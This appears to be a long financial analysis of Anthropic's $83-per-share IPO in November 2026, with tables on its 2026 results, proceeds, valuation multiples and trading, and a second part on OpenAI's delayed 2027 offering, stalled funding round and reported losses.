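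There is good evidence of a shortage of computing capacity in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that it had asked cloud companies for more than they were willing to supply. It also paid a high price for short-term compute in the third quarter, even though this pushed it back into an operating loss. A company with spare capacity would have had little reason to do that.

A computing shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about demand in the 2030s, when about half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in computing commitments falls due. Other companies are also adding capacity, and Anthropic has already had to cut prices. If computing becomes plentiful, a competitor could rent it for less than Anthropic agreed to pay during the shortage.

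## What the figures meant for Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That was roughly 330 times its 2025 revenue, or 46 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. The 2025 results alone could not justify that price, and investors were mostly paying for the company's performance in 2026. In the first nine months of that year, Anthropic's revenue was seven times its total for 2025, and its operating loss was only $1.26 billion.

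### The 2026 results in the prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 of 26 October covered the first half of 2026, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. In the first half, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million.

Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was a fair-value charge on convertible notes and similar financing. In the cash flow statement, Franzen found another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments. These charges and the operating loss add up to $81.8 billion, so other items, such as interest on Anthropic's cash, must have brought in about $1.1 billion.

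The net loss still confused people on the day Anthropic set its share price. ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026) treated the six-month loss of $80.7 billion as a sign of how much the company was spending, but its operating expenses in that period were about $17 billion. The business brought in $3.93 billion more cash than it used.

The results by quarter show how quickly the business changed. The first-quarter operating loss and the last two rows are calculations:

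| 2026, in billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Operating profit or loss | -1.67 | 0.97 | -0.57 |
| Adjusted operating margin | -13% | 19% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating income | about -0.6 | about 2.2 | about 2.5 |
| Costs left out of the adjusted figure | about 1.1 | about 1.2 | about 3.1 |

Rijo notes that the 2026 statements are unaudited, so buyers had to rely mainly on figures that had received less outside checking than the 2025 accounts.

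### Adjusted operating income

Adjusted operating income is a company's own measure of operating profit that leaves out some costs. Accounting rules do not define it, so each company chooses what to exclude, but the SEC requires companies to show how they calculated it from the official figure.

Anthropic's adjusted operating income excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. In the first half of 2026, these expenses totaled about $2.31 billion. Excluding them turned an operating loss of $693 million into adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue.

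An engineer who receives $200,000 in cash and $300,000 in shares adds $500,000 to Anthropic's operating costs but only $200,000 to its adjusted costs. The adjusted figure is useful for judging how much cash the business needs, but it understates what the engineer costs the owners because it ignores dilution. If Anthropic stopped granting shares, it would probably have to pay its staff more cash to keep them.

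In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss but an adjusted profit. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) attributed the loss to computing costs. Anthropic gave two main causes: $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges from a program that matches employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

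The adjusted margin already excludes the donations, so compute better explains its fall from 19% to 15%. Nolan also attributes the fall largely to short-term compute.

Even after the adjustments, Anthropic's margin was negative in every quarter of 2025, and by much more than the 13% of early 2026, according to Nolan.

### Pricing and proceeds

Anthropic (2026) began its roadshow on 10 November, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, listed the same number of shares and price range. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and increased the number of shares to 980 million.

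The banks running an offering collect orders during the roadshow and can raise the price or sell more shares if orders exceed the supply. Anthropic did both, which is good evidence of strong demand. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company also set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors.

Multiplying each block of shares by $83 gives the proceeds before the banks' fees:

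| | Shares | Proceeds, in billions of dollars (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sold by Anthropic | 956,351,354 | 79.38 |
| Sold by existing stockholders | 23,648,646 | 1.96 |
| Extra shares sold through the banks' option | 147,000,000 | 12.20 |
| Private sale to seven business partners | 313,253,007 | 26.00 |
| Total | 1,440,253,007 | 119.54 |

Reports on the offering gave several different totals, depending on which rows they included:

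- $64.3 billion, in the ABC News report, is the earlier 825 million shares at $78, the top of the old range.
- $81.3 billion is the 980 million shares at $83. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) used this figure to compare the offering with the previous record, the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June.
- $93.5 billion adds the shares that the banks had an option to sell.
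- $119.5 billion adds the private sale. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, describes it as the total for Anthropic and its selling co-founders together.

Anthropic's own part was $117.6 billion, enough to cover nearly 15 years of operating losses at the 2025 rate. But its compute commitments had grown so much that the same money would cover only about 20 months of payments at the level due in the year after September 2026.

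### Two ways to count the shares

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion or $1.1 trillion, depending on which shares are counted. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gave the higher figure, a fully diluted valuation that implies about 18 billion shares. That count includes shares not yet issued that employees and others have a right to receive.

Market capitalization counts only shares that already exist. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, put the number at about 13.37 billion, which gives a market capitalization of $1.11 trillion at $83 a share. Some data providers list only 7.73 billion shares because they leave out the non-voting Class N shares.

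The fully diluted figure is better for judging the price, because a buyer will eventually share the company with everyone who has a right to shares. It slightly overstates the value if some of those people have to pay for their shares, since their payments would add to the company's cash.

Comparing a fully diluted market value with one that isn't fully diluted can hide a large change. On 3 December, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put Anthropic's market value at $1.57 trillion, with the shares at $118.86. That is only slightly higher than AP's $1.5 trillion, although the share price had risen 43%. By then the fully diluted value was about $2.1 trillion.

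Duprey seems to have made a similar mistake on 24 November, when the shares were at $76.42. He valued the existing shares at $1.02 trillion and concluded that Anthropic had lost most of its gain since May, when private investors valued it at $965 billion. But valuations in private funding rounds are usually based on the fully diluted share count. By that count, Anthropic was still worth about $1.4 trillion, over 40% more than in May.

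### The revenue multiple

A revenue multiple is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. Investors often use it for companies without steady profits, because dividing by a loss gives a meaningless number. The result depends heavily on which year's revenue they choose:

| Revenue used | Revenue, in billions of dollars | Multiple at $1.5 trillion | Multiple at $1.11 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
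| 2025 | 4.59 | 327 | 242 |
| First half of 2026, doubled | 32.6 | 46 | 34 |
| 12 months to September 2026 | 35.3 | 43 | 31 |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | 67.8 | 22 | 16 |

All the multiples are calculated. The revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 comes from Duprey and combines revenue from the last three months of 2025 and the first nine of 2026.

Doubling first-half revenue gives a cautious annual figure for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives a figure closer to the size of the business when the shares went on sale, but it depends on customers continuing to spend at the same rate, and many of them can leave with little notice.

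Anthropic's 2025 results could explain little of the $1.5 trillion price. A buyer at that price would have paid $327 for each dollar of 2025 revenue. If yearly revenue had stayed at that level and Anthropic had kept all of it as profit, the company would have needed more than 300 years to earn back the price.

If Anthropic's growth eventually slows and investors will pay only 10 times revenue, it would need annual revenue of $150 billion to justify a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That is 33 times its 2025 revenue but only 2.2 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

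With revenue of $150 billion, buyers would only get their money back. To earn 10% a year for three years, they would need the company to be worth $2.0 trillion, which would take revenue of about $200 billion at the same multiple. New shares issued in the meantime would raise the revenue required.

The 2025 results still had some influence on how investors saw the company because they were the low base for the growth rates in the prospectus, such as a 1,127% rise in third-quarter revenue from a year earlier.

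The figures also made Anthropic look less profitable on measures that covered the past 12 months. Duprey gave an operating margin of -11.6% for that period, which implies a loss of about $4.1 billion. The first nine months of 2026 account for $1.26 billion of that loss, so the other $2.8 billion or so must have come from the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic had much less revenue.

### How the shares traded

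The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November and moved sharply in both directions:

| Time | Share price | Compared with $83 (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 23 November, close | $87.64 | +6% |
| 24 November, during the day | $76.42 | -8% |
| 3 December, close (calculated) | $121.04 | +46% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. in New York | $114.44 | +38% |

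On the first day of trading, Anthropic's share price briefly passed $115, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day because of worries about AI.

Anthropic and the other sellers would have raised about $16 billion more if they could have sold every share in the offering at the first day's closing price. Three trading days later, buyers in the offering were losing money, so the $83 offering price could look too low or too high depending on the day.

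Duprey's headline figure of nearly $500 billion is the fall from the highest price on the first day to a low on the fourth day. Very few people can have bought at that peak. Someone who paid $83 in the offering was down 8% when the price was $76.42.

The price then rose by more than half in about a week. By 4 December the shares were up for a seventh straight trading day, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reported that they reached a record of $124.17 that morning, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes. AI shares fell widely that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) linked the sell-off to OpenAI's flat revenue and to reports that the chipmaker Nvidia would miss a filing deadline.

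Between 24 November and 3 December, Anthropic's fully diluted valuation rose from about 300 to about 480 times 2025 revenue. The 2025 accounts were the same on both dates, so the whole change came from investors' expectations for later years and from market conditions.

Some of the demand may have had little to do with Anthropic's results. The company is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, on 21 December. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares whatever the price, and other investors may have bought in anticipation. Newly listed companies used to wait much longer to join, but ABC News reported that Nasdaq changed its rules in May to let some very large ones in quickly.

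The offering also put only about 8% of Anthropic's existing shares on the market, so a modest change in demand can move the price a lot. More shares will become available as employees and early investors are allowed to sell. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026).

### Why investors paid the price

The best argument for the price is that Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its costs. The company lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, but only about 4 cents in the first nine months of 2026. An investor who expected this trend to continue could reasonably treat the 2025 loss as the cost of building a much larger business.

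Large customers were also spending more. By the end of September, more than 1,900 of them had each generated at least $1 million in revenue over 12 months, and about 250 had generated at least $10 million. These customers are harder to win than individual subscribers, but Anthropic can sell them more as they find new uses for Claude.

Several analysts thought the shares were worth far more than $83. Needham, an investment bank, began its coverage with a buy recommendation and a $150 target. Canaccord, another bank, set a target of $135, which Moadel (2026) reported in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* on the day the shares first fell below the offering price. Needham's target implies a fully diluted value of about $2.7 trillion, or 40 times annualized third-quarter revenue. That valuation would require several more years of rapid growth.

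Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, was more cautious. He wrote that Anthropic had shown "efficient use of capital", but that running more of its own computing infrastructure would test this. His caution seems right, because Anthropic's good second-quarter results came before most of its long-term compute contracts began to cost it money.

### Why others doubted it

Before the offering, PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes estimated that Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion, slightly less than investors later paid. He thought the value could fall to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and its revenue did not keep up. After the first day of trading, he said in Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) that "the growth plan is largely priced in." If he is right, buyers would gain little even if Anthropic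 met its targets, and lose money if it fell short.

Anthropic warned in the S-1 that "our losses will continue" as it invested in growth. It also wrote that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates and could not promise that it would grow at all. Such warnings are weak evidence on their own, since companies include them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic's results support them. The company made an operating profit in only one of the last seven quarters, the second quarter of 2026, and its growth slowed in the third.

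Another concern is the 5% to 7% of 2026 revenue that came from customers later found to be breaking Anthropic's usage policies. In the first half, that was $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, about as much as the company's second-quarter operating profit. If investors valued this revenue like the rest, it accounted for $75 billion to $105 billion of the $1.5 trillion valuation.

Cutting off those customers would probably have cost Anthropic less than these figures suggest, because it was short of compute and could have sold much of the freed capacity to others. The loss would be larger in a weaker market, when Anthropic might not find buyers for that capacity.

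Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. As resellers and investors, the three companies gain from selling Claude, but they could favor their own models or ask for a larger cut.

Anthropic's shareholders have little power to change course if they think the company is spending too much. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, chooses a majority of the board. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors another reason to resist pressure from shareholders.

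Duprey added that high interest rates reduce the value of profits a company will earn far in the future. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $68 today at an interest rate of 4%, but $61 at 5%. Much of Anthropic's share price depends on distant profits, but interest rates do not explain why it fell in November. The yield on 10-year US government bonds was 4.92% on 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64, and 5.08% on 3 December, when they closed at about $121.

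## What the figures meant for OpenAI's postponed public offering

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft S-1 in June 2026 and now aims to go public in the first half of 2027. Reports that it might wait until 2027 appeared ten days after its 2025 accounts leaked, but nothing published so far shows that the leak caused the delay. Investors have since found new reasons to hesitate. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and in early December it was still trying to fill a private funding round that values it at $1.25 trillion, about 96 times its 2025 revenue.

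### How the offering moved to 2027

OpenAI and the people around it have given several reasons for waiting:

| Date in 2026 | Timing | Reason | Who gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 June | Undecided | Some plans are easier for a private company | OpenAI |
| 25 June | Leaning toward 2027 | Volatile technology shares, $1 trillion target | Press reports |
| 19 August | 2027, or sooner | Enough cash to choose its moment | Sarah Friar, to staff |
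| 11 September | Not 2026 | AI safety | Sam Altman |
| 4 November | Ready in 2027 | None reported | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president |
| 1 December | First half of 2027 | Private fundraising still under way | Press reports |

OpenAI initially expected to list in 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. On 2 June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that OpenAI's S-1 would probably be public by the time Anthropic set a price, so that investors could compare the two companies. But the only OpenAI figures available to people buying Anthropic's shares in November were leaked ones.

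OpenAI was already cautious when it announced its draft filing on 8 June, saying that "it may be a while" before an offering but that the filing let it go public sooner if that turned out to be best. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) quotes this statement and relays the *New York Times* report of 25 June that advisers had warned OpenAI that volatile technology shares could put off individual investors.

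Meanwhile, Altman was pressing the advisers to seek a $1 trillion valuation, 17% more than private investors had paid in March. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had rejected an earlier listing at a lower price. The two reasons are connected, since nervous investors make a high price harder to get. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13% on the news.

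In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would go public in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing fast. She called the offering "another fundraise" and said the money raised in March gave the company flexibility, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). CNBC, which first reported her remarks, said investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before it listed.

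Altman ruled out going public in 2026 in an interview with *Fortune* on 11 September. Estrada (2026) notes in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that this was the first time anyone at OpenAI had done so on the record. Altman said it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

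Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety concerns seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present problems. Her doubt is reasonable, because OpenAI had been leaning toward 2027 for 11 weeks before the interview. Safety therefore cannot have been the original reason, though it may have settled the decision. Anthropic faced the same concerns and still went public in November.

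In early November, Brockman repeated that OpenAI expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 1 December, the *Financial Times* narrowed the timing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes gives the same timing in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

### Whether the leak caused the delay

The main evidence linking the leaked accounts to the postponement is the timing, and other events weaken that evidence. OpenAI warned a week before the leak that an offering might take a while. By early May, PitchBook had moved its forecast for the offering from the fourth quarter of 2026 to mid- or late 2027. It argued in *OpenAI the IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* (2026) that investors would first need to see how $1.15 trillion of infrastructure obligations would turn into cash. This was an outsider's judgment,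 not OpenAI's plan, but it shows that doubts about a 2026 listing did not depend on the leaked accounts.

The leak also gave the best-informed people little new information. OpenAI's managers knew the losses and knew that an S-1 would make them public. Large investors had probably seen the accounts, or something close to them, before investing. The leak mainly informed the general public, whose enthusiasm worried the advisers in June. This is the best argument that the leak mattered, but the reported warning was about volatile shares, with no mention of the accounts.

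The losses may have contributed to the postponement even if their publication did not. A company that uses a lot of cash has to sell more shares, or sell them at a higher price, to fund the same plans. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) reported that one backer of both companies said in April that joining OpenAI's latest round made sense only if OpenAI went public at $1.2 trillion or more. A 2026 listing below that valuation would also have disappointed investors like this one.

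### Private valuations and the unfinished round

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, when it closed its $122 billion round. In *OpenAI's Fundraising; The (Dismal) IPO Class of 2021*, Peers stressed that the $122 billion consisted of commitments, so OpenAI did not necessarily have all of the money at once.

In September OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand fell short, and by the end of October the company had cut its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The *Financial Times* first reported the cut, and CNBC confirmed it on 31 October, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Some investors had reduced their allocations before a 30 October deadline.

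OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), which cites Bloomberg and a person who spoke to Reuters. No later report gives a higher amount. On 1 December the *Financial Times*, citing six people familiar with the round, reported that OpenAI had given investors more time. One financial adviser told the newspaper that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

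All the multiples in this table are calculations. The last column uses third-quarter revenue times four:

| | Valuation, in billions of dollars | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Multiple of annualized third-quarter 2026 revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, March round | 852 | 65 | 21 |
| OpenAI, June target for its offering | 1,000 | 77 | 25 |
| OpenAI, September plan | at least 1,400 | 107 | 35 |
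| OpenAI, revised plan | 1,250 | 96 | 31 |
| Anthropic, offering price | 1,500 | 327 | 22 |

OpenAI looks much cheaper than Anthropic relative to 2025 revenue, but considerably more expensive relative to recent revenue. This largely explains why the round has been hard to fill. An investor choosing between them in November could pay 22 times annualized revenue for Anthropic, which was close to breaking even, or 31 times for OpenAI, which had an operating loss larger than its revenue.

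HedgeCo.Net's article says the $1.25 trillion valuation includes the new money, while 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, says it does not. The difference is at most $20 billion, which would raise the valuation from 96 to 97 times 2025 revenue.

Anthropic's offering made OpenAI's price harder to justify, partly because Anthropic had first hoped for $2 trillion. One investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". OpenAI's price of $1.25 trillion is 17% below Anthropic's offering price. Two investors said OpenAI might have to list for less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment toward AI improved (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*).

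The full $20 billion would cover about 11.5 months of operating losses at the 2025 rate, and the $11 billion received by November would cover about six. The full amount would last about 4.5 months at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.

OpenAI is in no immediate danger of running out of cash. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to 杨. The round matters more as a test of OpenAI's valuation. It also affects how easily OpenAI can raise money elsewhere, because the company has no rating from the major credit agencies and has to pay more to borrow.

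### OpenAI's reported results for 2026

OpenAI has published no accounts for 2026. Its figures come from people who have seen its finances or its presentations to investors, and some are more reliable than others:

| | Billions of dollars | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-quarter revenue | about 10 | Fairly firm: OpenAI told investors, and several outlets reported it |
| Third-quarter operating loss | about 13.5 | Fairly firm, but unaudited |
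| First-quarter cash burn | 3.7 | One outlet's report |
| Revenue for 2026 | 35 | A forecast with little time left to go wrong |
| Cash burn for 2026 | 45 | A forecast from unnamed sources |
| Revenue for 2027 | 105 | A target |
| Cash burn for 2027 | 40 | A forecast that depends on the revenue target |

OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter includes stock-based pay, so it is comparable with the $20.92 billion operating loss for 2025. The company lost about 65% of that amount in a single quarter, but its revenue grew faster than its losses, so the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.60 in 2025 to about $1.35. Anthropic lost about 3 cents per dollar of revenue in the same quarter.

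The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) is the original source for the forecasts of $45 billion and $40 billion. In February, OpenAI had expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, after burning about $8 billion in 2025. If the $45 billion forecast is right, OpenAI will burn about $41 billion in the last three quarters of 2026, or nearly $14 billion per quarter.

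杨 attributes most of the cash burn to computing contracts and hardware, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device. Earlier in the year, OpenAI put the cost of its computing contracts through 2030 at about $750 billion, which is more than the $600 billion target reported in February, so its plans may have grown again.

OpenAI's revenue run-rate has been its least reliable figure. In late September, press reports based on information given to investors put it at $70 billion. Two weeks later, documents the company had shared with its backers put it at close to $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* reports that a person familiar with the matter confirmed the lower figure to Reuters.

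It is unclear who was responsible for the $20 billion gap between OpenAI's new annualized revenue figure and the earlier, higher one. *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (The Irish Times, 2026) attributes the higher figure to OpenAI, while *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) compares the new figure only with earlier reports.

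The lower figure fits the other evidence better. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, which implies about $29 billion at the end of June. That is consistent with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or $27 billion at an annual rate. Reaching $70 billion by September would have required growth of about 140%.

### Whether OpenAI's own filing could look better

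When Anthropic's S-1 came out, some analysts expected OpenAI's to compare well with it. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) gives two reasons: OpenAI's revenue growth was speeding up while Anthropic's was slowing, and OpenAI had a large consumer business as well as business customers.

The growth argument was strong in October, when OpenAI's quarterly growth had just caught up with Anthropic's. Friar had said that OpenAI's run-rate rose 20% between June and July, and that its run-rate from businesses rose 32%. Programmers were also using OpenAI's models more after it cut prices.

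The evidence since then is much weaker. OpenAI's run-rate at the end of November was still about $50 billion, almost a fifth below its internal forecast for the quarter, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026). The report, which originated with the *Wall Street Journal*, attributes the shortfall mainly to a weak debut for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. If the run-rate had kept rising by 20% a month, it would have reached $72 billion.

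If OpenAI's run-rate stayed flat at $50 billion a year, its accounts would still show fourth-quarter revenue of $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because the run-rate rose during the third quarter. OpenAI would come within about $0.1 billion of its $35 billion forecast for 2026. If the run-rate remained flat after that, quarterly revenue would stop growing in the first quarter of 2027, just before the planned offering.

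The $105 billion target for 2027 looks very ambitious. OpenAI would have to average $8.75 billion a month, more than twice its November pace. Its run-rate would need to grow from $50 billion by nearly 10% every month from December 2026 to the end of 2027.

The consumer business is a more lasting difference. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying customers, about twice the number TechSpot gave in June. It had also signed up 100,000 advertisers by October, and advertising could bring in money from free users. Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital told Forlini that OpenAI's consumer brand was strong, and Jonathan Tower, who runs the venture firm Catapult, thought it could lead to higher margins.

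But no reliable figure shows how much OpenAI's advertisers spend. Most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from businesses, as Brockman said in November, so its growth increasingly depends on the market where it competes directly with Anthropic. Price cuts may win customers there while reducing the profit on each one. Tower himself warned that investors were confusing the size of the AI opportunity with the profitability of the companies pursuing it.

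OpenAI's net loss could also look better, because its investors' convertible interests should no longer cause fair-value charges. Anthropic's fair-value charges in the first half of 2026 were so large that OpenAI could report the smaller net loss for the year, even though its business lost far more.

On the evidence available in early December, OpenAI's filing would probably show a broader customer base and a larger 2025 business than Anthropic's. It would also show slower growth over 2026 as a whole and a much larger operating loss. The case for a better filing now depends mainly on advertising and consumer margins, for which there are no public figures.

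### What OpenAI's S-1 will have to show

The SEC normally requires audited accounts for the previous year from any company going public after mid-February. An offering in the spring of 2027 would therefore include audited results for 2024, 2025 and 2026. Readers could then check the leaked figures against official ones, although OpenAI may have regrouped some costs since the leak.

The most useful additions would be in the cash flow statement and the notes:

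- Operating cash flow for 2025 would replace the estimate of $8 billion, and show how much of OpenAI's computing it paid for with Microsoft credits.
- A schedule of computing contracts would show what OpenAI owes each year. The totals in circulation, from $600 billion to $1.15 trillion, cannot all describe the same obligations.
- The accounting policies would explain where OpenAI records the cost of free users, and which sales through Microsoft it books net.
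- The notes on ownership would identify the other owners who bore $21.82 billion of the 2025 net loss, and the share count would allow a proper estimate of dilution.

Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, reports that the opacity of OpenAI's finances has already frustrated investors during the current funding round. The confusion over the run-rate probably added to their frustration. The SEC expects companies that use measures like run-rate in a prospectus to define them and explain how they calculate them.

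The filing may show investors how large OpenAI's consumer business is without settling whether it makes money. Accounting rules require a company to divide its revenue into meaningful categories, so OpenAI will probably have to report how much comes from subscriptions, business sales and advertising. But it has to report profit for each part only if its managers run them as separate segments.

Anthropic's shares began trading 24 days after it published its S-1. If OpenAI takes as long and keeps to its plan to list in the first half of 2027, it will have to publish its own S-1 by about 6 June.
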